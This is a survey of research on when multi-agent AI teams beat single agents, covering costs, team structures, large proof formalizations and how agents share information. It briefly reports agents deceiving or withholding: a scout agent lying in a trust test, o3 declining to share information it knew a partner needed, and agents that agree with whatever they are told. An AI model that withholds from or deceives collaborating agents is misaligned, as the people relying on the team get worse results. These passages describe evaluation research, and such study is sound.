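For Sol, the team cost less per point gained than maximum effort (25 cents versus 32) and took no longer than the single agent. Maximum effort gained more points but took three times as long. The difference in cost per point is uncertain, though, because the team's cost ranges from 15 to 80 cents across the confidence interval of its gain.

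A different model was better value. One Opus agent at medium effort scored higher than Sol at maximum effort, cost less and finished in about half the time. Comparing only Sol alone with Sol in a team would not have shown this.

### Does the rule survive?

Sol's single agent scored 77.6%, far above the rule's 45%, and a team still helped. This doesn't contradict the rule, because Kim and colleagues meant it for equal budgets, and in Vals AI's test Sol's team spent two and a half times as much as the single agent.

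Sol alone scored 77.6% for $1.22 and 89.0% for $4.82. A straight line between those two points gives about 83.5% for the $3.07 the team spent, 1.4 points below the team's 84.9%. If the first extra dollars help more than later ones, as often happens, the single agent would have come closer to the team's score or passed it. Vals AI ran no setting in between, so this is only an estimate. The scoring also differs, because an app that passes three-quarters of its tests isn't the same as an agent that solves three-quarters of its tasks.

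So Sol's gain limits the rule's use without refuting it. The rule doesn't help a builder who is willing to pay more decide whether a team is a good way to spend the money, and it doesn't account for time. Kim and colleagues themselves depart from the rule by recommending a decentralized team for tasks with many tools, where their single agent already scored 63%.

The other half of the rule, that teams help when one agent is weak, did badly in a test by Yang and Shi. They simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company, and registered their plan in advance. The team's three agents ran on the same model. One talked to the customer, one worked with the database and one advised on company policy. The team lost in 12 of the 13 usable combinations of model and business and tied in the other, trailing by an average of about 30 points. In the two combinations where the single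 agent scored clearly below 45%, the team lost by 13 and 22 points.

Much of the team's loss came from running out of tokens. Yang and Shi capped the team at four times what a single agent used in a fairly long conversation, and conversations that hit the cap account for about three-quarters of the loss. When they removed the cap for the two weak combinations, one team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, and the other still lost by 10 points. The checking didn't clearly reduce improper changes to the database. The single agent made such changes in 55 of 1,950 conversations and the team in 43, a difference that could be chance.

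The team had a serious flaw, however. The agent that gave the orders couldn't see the descriptions of the database tools, and only about a quarter of its orders to change something went through exactly as written. A repair raised this to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi didn't rerun the full experiment. When a different model played the customer, the team led by 10 points with the combination that had previously tied. The study is good evidence against this particular team but weaker evidence against customer service teams in general.

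On scientific data analysis, a single agent scored poorly and the best team did much better. In *ST-Bench* (2026), GPT-5 alone scored 11 out of 100, and nine of ten team configurations beat it, the best with 32. But the single model had only one turn to answer, so the teams probably had far more computation.

An agent can score badly because the job involves more information than fits in one context window, or because the model can't do that kind of work. The score alone doesn't show which is the cause. Adding agents may help with the first problem but does little for the second. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, the accuracy of small models with seven or eight billion parameters kept falling as the number of agents grew.

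### Ready-made team designs

Many builders adopt a published team design instead of creating their own. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt six of these designs in a common framework, BenchAgent, and compared them with a single agent. All used GPT-4.1, now an old model. Each of the three runs had 3,302 questions across ten sets covering mathematics, reading, reasoning and programming.

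Of the six designs, only EvoAgent, which generates its own team for each problem, beat the single agent overall. It got 79.70% of answers right, compared with 76.65% for the single agent, and used about 27% more tokens. About two-thirds of its lead came from one set of reasoning puzzles, and it did worse than the single agent at mathematics. The other five designs scored 1.71 to 8.76 points lower than the single agent.

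Some of those five still did very well on one kind of task. ChatEval, in which several agents discuss an answer, was 22 points better than the single agent at following detailed instructions, but it did worse overall and used more than four times as many tokens over the whole test. A builder with only one kind of task can get better results from several agents than these averages suggest.

The results are less one-sided on GAIA, a benchmark of 165 questions that require tools such as web search. Three of the six designs beat the single agent, and the best, Jarvis, scored 46.7% against 37.6%. These results came from a single run, and when Fu and colleagues repeated it with Qwen3-32B, all six scored below the single agent. They also tested GPT-4.1 inside Claude Code, which can create its own helpers. This setup answered 66.7% of the questions correctly with about a ninth of the single agent's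 tokens. Its tools and limits were different, so the improvement can't be attributed to the team structure, but the result suggests that the software around a model can matter more than the number of agents.

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) found that automatically generated multi-agent designs consistently did worse than single agents and cost more.

### A procedure for deciding

A builder can settle the question for a particular task with a few days of testing.

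1. Run one agent on about 50 real tasks. For each, record the score, the time and the full cost, including the context that the agent rereads. If the result is good enough, stop there. Fewer tasks may not reveal much, given that 20 per combination left Kim and colleagues with an uncertainty of about 20 points either way.
2. Read the failures. An agent that ran out of room or missed places it should have looked is a candidate for help from others. One that misunderstood the task or couldn't do it probably needs a better model.
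3. Improve the single agent. Try a stronger model and then more reasoning effort, and work out the cost per point of each. It is also worth letting the agent answer several times and taking the most common answer.
4. List the parts of the task and mark which can finish without waiting for another. If most have to wait, keep one agent. Note how much each part has to read, since a specification that every subagent needs is a cost that every subagent repeats. Two agents that edit the same code bring problems of their own.
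5. Run the smallest team that fits those parts, with a check on the results, on the same tasks and with the same tools. Give it the same cap as the best single agent. *MAC-Bench* (2026), which tests one single-agent system and four team systems, sets a cap for each task that covers every token any model reads or writes. Such a cap is strict on teams. Yang and Shi found in a pilot that a single agent read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, and chose to count only the written ones. For most builders a cap in dollars is simpler, because it already reflects the lower price of reread text.
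6. Compare the two task by task, and work out the gain, its confidence interval, the cost per point and the time saved. Keep the team if its gain is bigger than chance would explain and no single agent offers the same for less, or if the time is worth the money. In the Vals AI test, someone with $4.50 per app and no deadline should have chosen one Opus agent at medium effort. With a limit of 15 minutes per app, only Sol at medium effort was fast enough, and the team was the better choice.
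7. Repeat the test when the model changes. The lead agent and the instructions that gained Sol 7.3 points at medium effort gained Opus nothing.

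## Dividing the work among agents

Anyone building a team of agents has to choose how the agents split the job, what information each one gets, and how to combine their results into one answer. Most systems use one of six structures or a mixture of them.

| Structure | What each agent sees | Where the final answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | The task only | A vote, or a check that picks out a good attempt |
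| Lead agent with subagents | The lead sees the whole task and the subagents' reports; a subagent sees its own part | The lead writes it |
| Fixed sequence of roles | What the previous role produced | The last role, often after some work has gone back for repair |
| Debate | The task and the other agents' latest answers | A vote after the final round |
| Group of peers | Whatever the others post or send | The product they build together, or the best result anyone posts |
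| Shared task board | The list of tasks, and the pieces its own task relies on | Finished pieces, which fit together by rules set in advance |

### Independent attempts with a vote

With voting, several agents answer the same question independently, and a program returns the most common answer. If each agent is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are unrelated, three agents have a correct majority 65% of the time, and nine agents 73%. On questions with many possible answers, a vote can help even if each agent is usually wrong, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so the right answer can still be the most common.

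In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) note that agents built on the same or similar models tend to make mistakes in the same places, so their judgments are less independent than those of a team of people. In the extreme case, if a model always gets the same 60% of questions right, taking more votes from it won't improve its accuracy.

A vote also discards a correct answer that only one agent found. If a program can check the answers, the builder can keep any attempt that passes. Suppose each attempt at a proof succeeds one time in ten. Nine independent attempts then include at least one success 61% of the time, although the successes are almost never a majority. So this structure suits short questions whose answers can be compared and problems whose solutions are easy to check. It's a poor fit for long jobs, since every agent repeats all the work.

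### A lead agent with subagents

Anthropic's research system of 2025 answers open-ended questions by searching the web. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes how it worked:

1. The lead agent reads the question, plans a strategy and saves the plan outside its context window, because the system cuts off text beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. It starts three to five subagents at once and gives each a part of the question.
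3. Each subagent searches in its own context window, judges what it finds, looks for gaps and reports back.
4. The lead combines the reports and decides whether to start more subagents.
5. When the lead has enough, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

A subagent can read many pages and return only the useful part, which keeps the lead agent's context window from filling up with search results. In one test, the task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. A team of agents divided up the work and found the answers, while a single agent searched one step at a time and failed.

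A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's internal test. Newer models have replaced both, and the team structure may explain only part of the gain. Agents used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that such teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on a problem.

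Many of the early failures came from poor delegation. The lead would start 50 subagents for a simple question, or give an assignment as vague as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that assignment, one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. Anthropic then had the lead give each subagent an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. The instructions also called for one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each for a comparison, and perhaps more than ten subagents for complex research.

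The lead also had to wait for a whole batch of subagents to finish, so one slow search could hold up everything, and it couldn't redirect a subagent partway through. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, found that teams of agents scale according to laws that computer scientists worked out for networks of computers. The best known of these is Amdahl's law. If a fraction *s* of a job has to happen in sequence, *n* workers can finish it at most

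1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

times as fast as one worker. If planning and assembly take up a quarter of the job, five subagents make it at most 2.5 times as fast, and no number of subagents can make it more than four times as fast.

Anthropic judged in 2025 that most coding was a poor fit for this structure because the parts depend on each other too much. Leads now handle such jobs in different ways. In Vals AI's test of 50 web applications, the lead running on GPT 6 Sol handed out the parts within the first few minutes and tested the result itself. The lead running on Claude Opus 5.5 usually first wrote a shared contract that set out how the parts would fit together, then sent out successive waves of builders or testers. Waves add to the work that has to be done in sequence, and the Opus teams were slower than a single Opus agent. The test doesn't show whether the contract improved the apps, because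 the two leads also ran on different models.

### A fixed sequence of roles

The builder can also set the roles in advance and have each agent work on what the previous one produced. In *ReasFlow* (2026), a system for applied mathematics, one agent looks up relevant knowledge and drafts a plan for the proof. A proving agent then proves the individual lemmas, or intermediate results, and a checking agent examines the proofs. If the checker finds a problem, the work goes back to the prover. The checker is designed to be strict because a single missing inequality can invalidate a whole proof.

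A basic agent can sometimes solve the same problems as an elaborate one. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (2026) compared an elaborate agent with a basic one that alternated between writing a proof and checking it with Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. The elaborate agent solved 9 of 353 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars each. The basic agent solved the same 9 but cost more on the hardest problems.

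A checker is most useful if it doesn't depend on the work it checks. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026), teams made up of a lead agent and its "students" looked for a formula from the physics of water waves that takes different forms in different regions. One team's verifier wrote its own code and ran more than 6,000 tests. It rejected a wrong correction in the fifth round and found another error in the seventh, and the revised formula passed in the eighth. A team with only one student couldn't build the formula and explore other regions at the same time, and it stopped without a complete formula. The teams didn't all use the same models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of team structure.

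This structure suits work whose stages are known beforehand. However, a mistake in an early stage carries into later ones, where the agents may not have enough information to trace it.

Systems that write proofs often have this problem. They split a hard theorem into lemmas, then split any lemma they can't prove into smaller ones. *Maestro* (2026) points out that an attempt can fail because the prover needs a hint, the lemma is false, or the plan that produced the lemma was flawed. A system that gets no reason for the failure may keep splitting lemmas until the budget runs out. Maestro's provers report why they failed, and a coordinator that sees the whole proof can send a hint, correct the lemma or replan that part of the proof. With Claude Opus 5, Maestro proved 34 of 48 research-level theorems, compared with 19 for Claude Code running on the same model. When the sequence in *MechMath Agent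 Team* (2026) gets stuck, a group of agents proposes alternative strategies under different constraints, and another agent ranks them and starts new branches only from the best.

### Debate

Du and colleagues introduced the best-known form of debate in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). Several copies of a model first answer a question separately. Each copy then receives the others' answers and reasoning, with a request to consider them and answer again. After a set number of rounds, a program takes the majority answer. No copy has to defend a particular side, so the procedure is more like group revision than a formal debate.

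Three agents using an OpenAI model of the time solved 85% of a sample of grade-school math problems after two rounds of debate. One agent solved 77%, and a vote among agents that didn't debate solved 81%. But the debate also produced more answers than the vote. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues compared the two methods using the same number of answers, and debate did worse for the model and problems they tested. Three agents that answered once and then debated for two rounds wrote nine answers per problem and got about 83% right, while a vote among nine answers sampled from the same model got about 88%.

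More recent evidence is more favorable to discussion. In *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026), teams practice on 15 mathematics problems or 25 graduate-level knowledge questions to learn strategies for assigning roles, ordering the phases of a conversation and deciding who takes part in each. They then use these strategies on new benchmarks. Across five benchmarks in mathematics and physics, the teams averaged 66.7%. Their strongest member, working alone, averaged 48.8%, or 58.7% with as much computation as the team.

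Picking a correct answer whenever any member had one would have scored only 59.0%. The teams therefore solved problems that no member had solved on its first attempt, though some of those solutions may have come from the extra computation rather than the exchange. The teams' 8-point lead over the strongest member given equal computation is better evidence that the organization helped.

The gains varied widely across benchmarks and were largest where a team could tell correct from incorrect reasoning once a member had produced it, a property that organizational psychologists call demonstrability. Across eight benchmarks, the rank correlation between demonstrability and the improvement over the strongest member was 0.90. Debate therefore suits problems where a good argument is hard to find but easy to recognize. Otherwise the group can agree on a wrong answer, especially because agents tend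 to agree with what they are told even when it is wrong, as Lattimer and colleagues note.

### Why teams settle on one idea

Agents can also agree too early. Lattimer and colleagues use the term "idea basin" for a line of reasoning that a system settles into and doesn't leave. This can happen to an agent working alone. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) placed each solution on a map, with similar solutions close together, and found that a single run stayed in one basin for its whole budget. An agent's earlier attempts are in its context window, so each new attempt is likely to resemble them.

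Their remedy is to copy a run partway through into several branches and clear the context in some of them. In a task about polyominoes, shapes made of joined squares, three of four branches moved less than one unit on the map. The fourth, which started with a cleared context, moved 10.1 units into a new region. It also scored best, so the run continued from there and finished at 93.9, compared with a median of 84.6 for ordinary runs.

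Agents that exchange messages can all converge on the same approach. Agents that never communicate avoid this, but they can't correct or build on each other's work. Lattimer and colleagues propose a field called Agent Management Science, which borrows from research on human organizations, and they used this research to design a system for proving mathematical results. The system keeps agents apart while they explore alternative lines of reasoning, when variety is useful, then brings them together as a team to check each promising answer for errors.

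On 23 of the hardest problems from ArXivMath, a set of research-level questions, independent agents solved 35% (8 problems), a team of four solved 57% (13) and the phased organization solved 78% (18), all using GPT-6.1 Sol. The gap between 8 and 18 is too big to put down to luck, but the gap between 13 and 18 is less certain. Even if the phased system solved every problem the team of four did, plus five more, two equally good systems that differed on five problems would have all five favor the same system about one time in 16. The percentages also don't reflect cost, or how much of the gain came from exploring and how much from checking.

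Some mathematicians give their agents similar instructions. *Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026), a paper about a method for solving optimization problems, includes a prompt for an agent that directs up to 64 others. The prompt tells this agent to keep a register of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea, and not to reveal the favored approach to most of the others. The agents may share an idea only after developing it far enough to expose its strengths and gaps.

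A system can also lose variety when it combines results. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system that merges strategies from many agents in stages. If most strategies are variants of one idea, a rarer idea may disappear before any agent has explored it properly. The paper suggests sorting strategies by their central idea, exploring each group separately and comparing the groups only afterward.

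But separation isn't always best. In another experiment, Lattimer and colleagues organized the same ten agents either as one group or as separate teams on tasks from ProgramLab. Which structure was better depended on the task, and the better one gained up to 13 points. This pattern matches contingency theory in management research, which holds that the best way to organize people depends on the work. The theory is easier to apply to agents than to people, since a builder can rewind the agents, reorganize them and run the same task again.

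### A group of peers

A group of peers has no lead. The agents choose their own work, post their findings where the others can read them, and respond to what they read. This suits broad searches in which nobody knows beforehand where the useful results are.

*你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？* (冷眸, 2026), a Chinese-language account of Anthropic's study of emerging multi-agent systems, describes how researchers asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum where they could review each other's findings. A separate agent judged whether each reported flaw was new and real.

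With the model Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using about 27 million output tokens, while agents that searched independently found 21 using about 6.5 million. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories that the independent agents had been told to search. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. The group's advantage was that it could decide where to look, and over time its agents built tools and specialized. The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so it makes sense to use both when the goal is to find as many as possible.

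Peers can also do open-ended research. In *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (2026), agents running on models from different families chose their own directions and built up a shared literature, as human researchers do. They worked on 12 problems that required finding a mathematical object with certain properties, plus two case studies, and produced new results on five problems.

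Agents that share a record need a way to keep mistakes out of it. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026) describes teams of agents that share a wiki containing the best verified solution to each problem, reusable lemmas, and reviewed notes on promising ideas and dead ends. The teams also hold scheduled forums where they criticize proposals and discuss guesses, but a guess counts as a result only after a program has verified it.

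Peers can also work on a single product. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini gave 16 agents a shared codebase and asked for a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. After nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, the agents had written 100,000 lines of code that could compile version 6.9 of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, for three types of processor. The job had a clear test of success, which was whether the kernel compiled.

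A team without a lead may have nobody to make decisions that affect everyone, as in the token-budget tests by Paliskara and colleagues. Mieczkowski and colleagues found that centralized and decentralized teams have different weaknesses, so adding a lead replaces some problems with others.

### A shared task board

A task board records what needs doing, what depends on what, and who has taken which task. In Claude Code's agent teams, according to Osmani, a task becomes available once the tasks it depends on are finished, and teammates can claim a new one whenever they are free. They can also message each other, which Claude Code's ordinary subagents can't do.

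The largest examples come from formalization, which means rewriting a mathematical proof in a language like Lean so that a computer can check it. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform where people and agents do this together. Each theorem has its own card, with an explanation in ordinary language and a formal statement that nobody can change after publication. The proofs are in separate files. An agent can prove a theorem outright or submit a proof-sketch, which proves the theorem on the assumption that certain other theorems hold. Those without a proof yet become open tasks for any agent to take.

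One example is the sensitivity conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. The conjecture is that if you choose more than half the corners of an *n*-dimensional cube, at least one of them has √n or more neighbors among the chosen corners. The proof-sketch derives this from three lemmas about matrices and a small linking result. An agent can prove one of the lemmas without opening the main proof, and once all the pieces have proofs, the platform marks the conjecture as proved.

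This avoids the delays that arise when many agents edit one large Lean project. In a shared project, a change to one result makes the computer recheck everything that depends on it, and all the work has to be merged through a single queue. That queue became the bottleneck in earlier projects with very large numbers of agents.

Two agents using the board may state the same lemma in incompatible ways, so neither can use the other's proof. To prevent this, the person who starts a project publishes official versions of the key lemmas, called milestones. People check the final goal, the definitions and the milestones, and the agents can add any other lemmas they need. Agents may also build on a false statement. In the sensitivity project, one agent based a sketch on a theorem that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added the missing condition, and the corrected theorem completed that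 branch of the proof.

Six agents used the Prove2Me platform to formalize a textbook in 13 days, producing 151,000 lines on two consumer subscriptions that cost about $400 in total. An earlier centralized project formalized a different textbook in a week, producing 130,000 lines with 30,000 agents and about $100,000 of computing. The models, the material and the way of counting costs all differed, so Chen and colleagues can't say how much of the difference is due to the platform.

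### Two proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem

The biggest test of the platform was Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote the first complete computer-checked version in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. The first attempts didn't use Prove2Me, and Anthropic says they failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents also duplicated work, according to *Prove2Me* (2026), a project page from Columbia University's DAPLab. On the platform, an agent could ask which unproved pieces were ready to work on, and any agent could split a piece into smaller ones.

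Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but an agent can still spend hours trying to prove a statement that is false. In the project described in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early. One false lemma passed a review because the reviewer had reasoned about one case without computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample before anyone had written a proof that relied on the lemma.

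The agents were often wrong about how long a piece would take. One agent estimated that a lemma would take a few days, until another noticed that it depended on a theorem the project had rated at months. A step that the agents had expected to take weeks took just over two hours, mostly because an earlier proof already contained the hard part. A board that assigned work by these estimates would often give agents the wrong pieces. On this project's board, agents could re-examine a piece and revise its estimate during the run.

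The platform checked each proof separately and took the statements that the proof relied on as given. So after the final theorem was proved, the team recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and then built them as a single project. Two outside checking tools also accepted the result. People wrote the one-line statement of the goal and occasionally set priorities, but they wrote no other mathematics.

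Keeping the pieces separate led to duplication. By Claude's own count, about two in five theorem statements inside the proof files repeated one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appeared in more than 300 files. The finished 13-million-line proof is correct, but it is hard for people to read, reuse or maintain.

In November, Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) described a second run with 1,000 agents and no Prove2Me. One agent was the lead and the other 999 were helpers. They received 60 statements to prove, including the final theorem, and these steps took a statement from assignment to finished proof:

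1. The lead splits the problem into parts and assigns them to helpers.
2. Helpers claim tasks in a shared database, where they also leave notes and log finished work. The database can handle many agents writing at once, so if two claim the same task at the same moment, it can give the task to only one of them.
3. Each helper writes its proof on its own machine, in its own copy of the project, and checks it with Lean.
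4. The helper asks to merge the proof into the shared main version, where a grader checks it.

The separate machines were necessary because a single shared machine reached its limits at about 100 agents. More than half of the runs at that size ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, and the researchers had to stop or restart them.

The 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours. They used about two billion output tokens, a third as many as the first team, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they had a head start and ran on a newer model. The 60 statements included 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, and the agents also received the definitions they needed and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. The run shows that a general-purpose database and one lead are enough to coordinate 1,000 agents on such a job, but not that 1,000 agents are better than a few dozen.

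Formalization suits a task board unusually well because the pieces have exact statements, a computer can easily check each one, and pieces that pass will fit together. Software tests give a weaker guarantee, since code can pass its own tests and still fail alongside a teammate's code. A report or a business plan may have no automatic check at all, so a lead agent or a person has to judge whether the finished pieces belong together.

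## Passing information between agents

An agent can use its partners' findings only if they reach its context window. A builder therefore has to decide what each agent shares, with whom, when, and whether through a message or a shared store. Most builders fix some of these choices in advance and leave the rest to the agents.

### What to send, to whom, when and how

An agent can pass on everything it has read, a summary, or a single fact. Passing on everything means the sender doesn't have to guess what matters, but it fills up the recipient's context window. A summary takes up less space, but it can leave out a detail the recipient needed.

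The more agents receive a message, the more tokens the team has to read. If one agent in a team of 20 broadcasts a 500-token message, the other 19 together read 9,500 tokens, and they read them again at every later step while the message stays in their context windows. If the message goes to only one agent, that agent reads 500 tokens at each step, but the sender has to know who needs the message.

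Information can change a plan only if it arrives before the recipient acts on that plan. For example, some agents placed group food orders before a colleague's request had entered their context windows, so the orders could not reflect it.

A message normally enters the recipient's context window automatically. With a shared store, such as a folder or a wiki, agents have to look for the information themselves. This suits long results that only a few agents need, but it works only if one agent writes the information down and another checks the store afterward. A store can also hold lessons for later tasks.

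Two common standards define how chatbots exchange information with other software and with each other. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic released in 2024, defines how a program offers tools, files and prompts to a chatbot, so that a builder can connect one database to products from several companies. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google announced in 2025, lets agents communicate with each other. Each agent publishes a card that lists its skills and address, and other agents can send it a task, follow the task's status and collect the result. With either standard, the agents still have to work out which fact a partner lacks, when to mention it, and whether to believe the reply.

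### A hidden-profile example

Facts are especially hard to pass on when nobody knows that anyone lacks them. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, group decisions in which members can find the right answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), a study of chatbots that guide human discussions, traces these tasks to the psychologists Stasser and Titus.

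Suppose three agents have to choose between two warehouses, and each fact is worth one point.

| Fact | Who has it | Point for |
|---|---|---|
| Dock Street has the lower rent | All three | Dock Street |
| Dock Street is closer to the highway | All three | Dock Street |
| Dock Street has newer loading bays | All three | Dock Street |
| Mill Road has more floor space | All three | Mill Road |
| Dock Street flooded last year | Agent A | Mill Road |
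| Mill Road has a permit for night deliveries | Agent B | Mill Road |
| Mill Road's landlord will pay for the shelving | Agent C | Mill Road |

On its own, each of the three agents sees Dock Street ahead by 3 points to 2, so a vote without discussion goes to Dock Street unanimously. If they share all seven facts, Mill Road wins 4 to 3. If one agent keeps its private fact to itself, the other two see a tie.

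Ordinary discussion favors the shared facts. Suppose each of the three agents mentions each fact it holds half the time. A given shared fact then comes up 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time, but a given private fact comes up only 50% of the time. All three private facts come up in only 0.5³ = 12.5% of discussions. The agents also mention each shared fact 1.5 times on average, and this repetition can look like confirmation.

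*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 tasks in which no group member starts with all the facts. Across 15 models, since replaced by newer ones, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, while single agents with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. People had the same trouble on three of the tasks, where members of human groups were right 38.5% of the time after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start.

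To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent post all its facts in the first round. On 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 3.7% to 92.6%, so the agents could use the facts once they had them. Merely telling agents to share everything helped less, raising accuracy from 23% to 47% on three tasks.

A lighter procedure worked almost as well as full disclosure. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two facts that mattered for the decision and gave one reason why the current favorite might be wrong. Each agent then summarized the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, and voted. GPT-4.1 reached 80% on the same 18 tasks, and two smaller Gemini models improved, one from 17% to 73% and the other from 4% to 74%. This procedure is probably more useful than full disclosure, which is practical with a dozen short facts but not when each agent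 has read hundreds of pages.

Longer discussion and assigned dissent, two other common remedies, were unreliable. GPT-4.1 groups did best with 15 rounds of discussion and got worse with 20. Telling one agent in four to dissent doubled GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49%, but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%.

### Anthropic's hidden-evidence experiment

Anthropic ran a similar test in August 2026 with newer models. Groups of four Claude agents discussed two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, then voted. Each model made 400 of these decisions. In the Mythos 5 groups, a majority voted for the right option about 85% of the time. For the other models, the figure was between 17% and 36%, although a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Choosing at random would be right half the time, so the shared evidence was leading most groups to the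 wrong option.

Anthropic concludes that more intelligent models perform better on these tasks. However, much of this trend depends on one model, Mythos 5, which performed far better than the rest.

An agent with a decisive fact needs other agents to believe it, but agents can also be too trusting. Anthropic tested this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could have noticed the contradictions. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 stayed near 85% accuracy, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Making agents more trusting in general would help in the first experiment and hurt in this one. But Mythos 5 did well in both, so a model can be good at weighing a lone colleague's evidence and still be hard to fool. Senders can help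 by naming the source of a fact so that the recipient can check it.

### When agents know that the data is split

Agents in a hidden-profile task don't know that their partners have different facts. *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removed this difficulty by giving each agent a slice of the data and a description of the problem. Each agent had to submit an answer for the whole dataset, such as the largest number or the full sorted list. The study tested every combination of 30 tasks, three models, six team sizes from 2 to 100 agents, and three communication channels, for 1,620 experiments.

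The teams still did badly. DeepSeek-V3.1 succeeded 36.9% of the time, GPT-OSS-120B 16.9% and Qwen3-Next 8.2%. Results were worse when more information had to move between agents. When each agent only had to pass on a partial result, such as its own largest number, pairs of GPT-OSS agents succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 97% for one agent that had all the data. On tasks such as sorting, where any agent may need data from any other, pairs succeeded 41% of the time and the single agent 80%. Teams of 50 never succeeded at these harder tasks. The single agent's success rate also fell, to 27%, because the amount of data grew with the size of the team.

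No channel was best for every model. DeepSeek scored 40% with broadcasts, 39% with direct messages and 32% with shared files, while GPT-OSS scored 14%, 20% and 16%. The agents often organized themselves sensibly. When they had to find the largest number, for example, nearly all of them reported to one agent without being told to. On the hardest tasks, however, having one agent collect everything made the results worse, because that agent couldn't process the volume.

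Liu and colleagues also classified what went wrong in about 300 runs. In 37% of them, some agents submitted an answer before they had enough information. One agent in a team of 100 answered after contacting only 28 others, and gave 208 when the right answer was 114. In 30% the agents submitted different answers, and in 29% an agent had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

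The researchers conclude that agents communicate well but reason poorly about what they receive. Their count of failures only partly supports this, because the most common failure was stopping too soon. A rule that no agent submits until every partner it needs has reported would target this failure.

### Telling unwillingness from inability

An agent may know exactly what a partner needs and still not send it, as o3 did in the free-sharing game. Yadav and colleagues tested all eight models with software doing either the asking or the answering. A low score when software asks suggests that the model is unwilling to share, while a low score when software answers suggests that the model is unable to do its part.

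The first three columns of figures show output as a share of the best possible. The last two show the change from the ordinary game when the prompt spelled out the best procedure and when agents earned a small bonus for each piece they shared.

| Model | Ordinary game | Software asks | Software answers | With procedure | With bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +2% | +1% |
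| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | +6% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +25% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% | +78% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +99% | +75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% | +21% | +10% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +83% | +191% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +64% | +20% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly the opposite of o3. It answered requests readily but was poor at asking for what it needed.

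The method doesn't separate the two causes completely. When software did the asking, o3-mini exchanged about 23 messages per finished task, up from 4 in the ordinary game, and submitted only 61% of the tasks for which it had all the pieces, down from 95%. Failing to submit a complete task doesn't withhold information from anyone, so the large number of requests probably interfered. o3 submitted less than half of its complete tasks even in the ordinary game. The "software asks" column therefore measures how well an agent handles many messages as well as how willing it is to help. For o3, the notes about bargaining are separate evidence of reluctance.

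Yadav and colleagues recommend a written procedure for models that can't do the task well and a bonus for models that can but don't. GPT-5-mini was an exception, because its weakness was answering requests, which would call for a bonus, but it gained more from the procedure. Since the procedure raised the average output of all eight models and takes only a few lines, it makes sense to try it first. Hiding the other agents' revenue, some shared messages and the agent's own past notes more than doubled GPT-4.1-mini's output but lowered Sonnet 4's by 15%.

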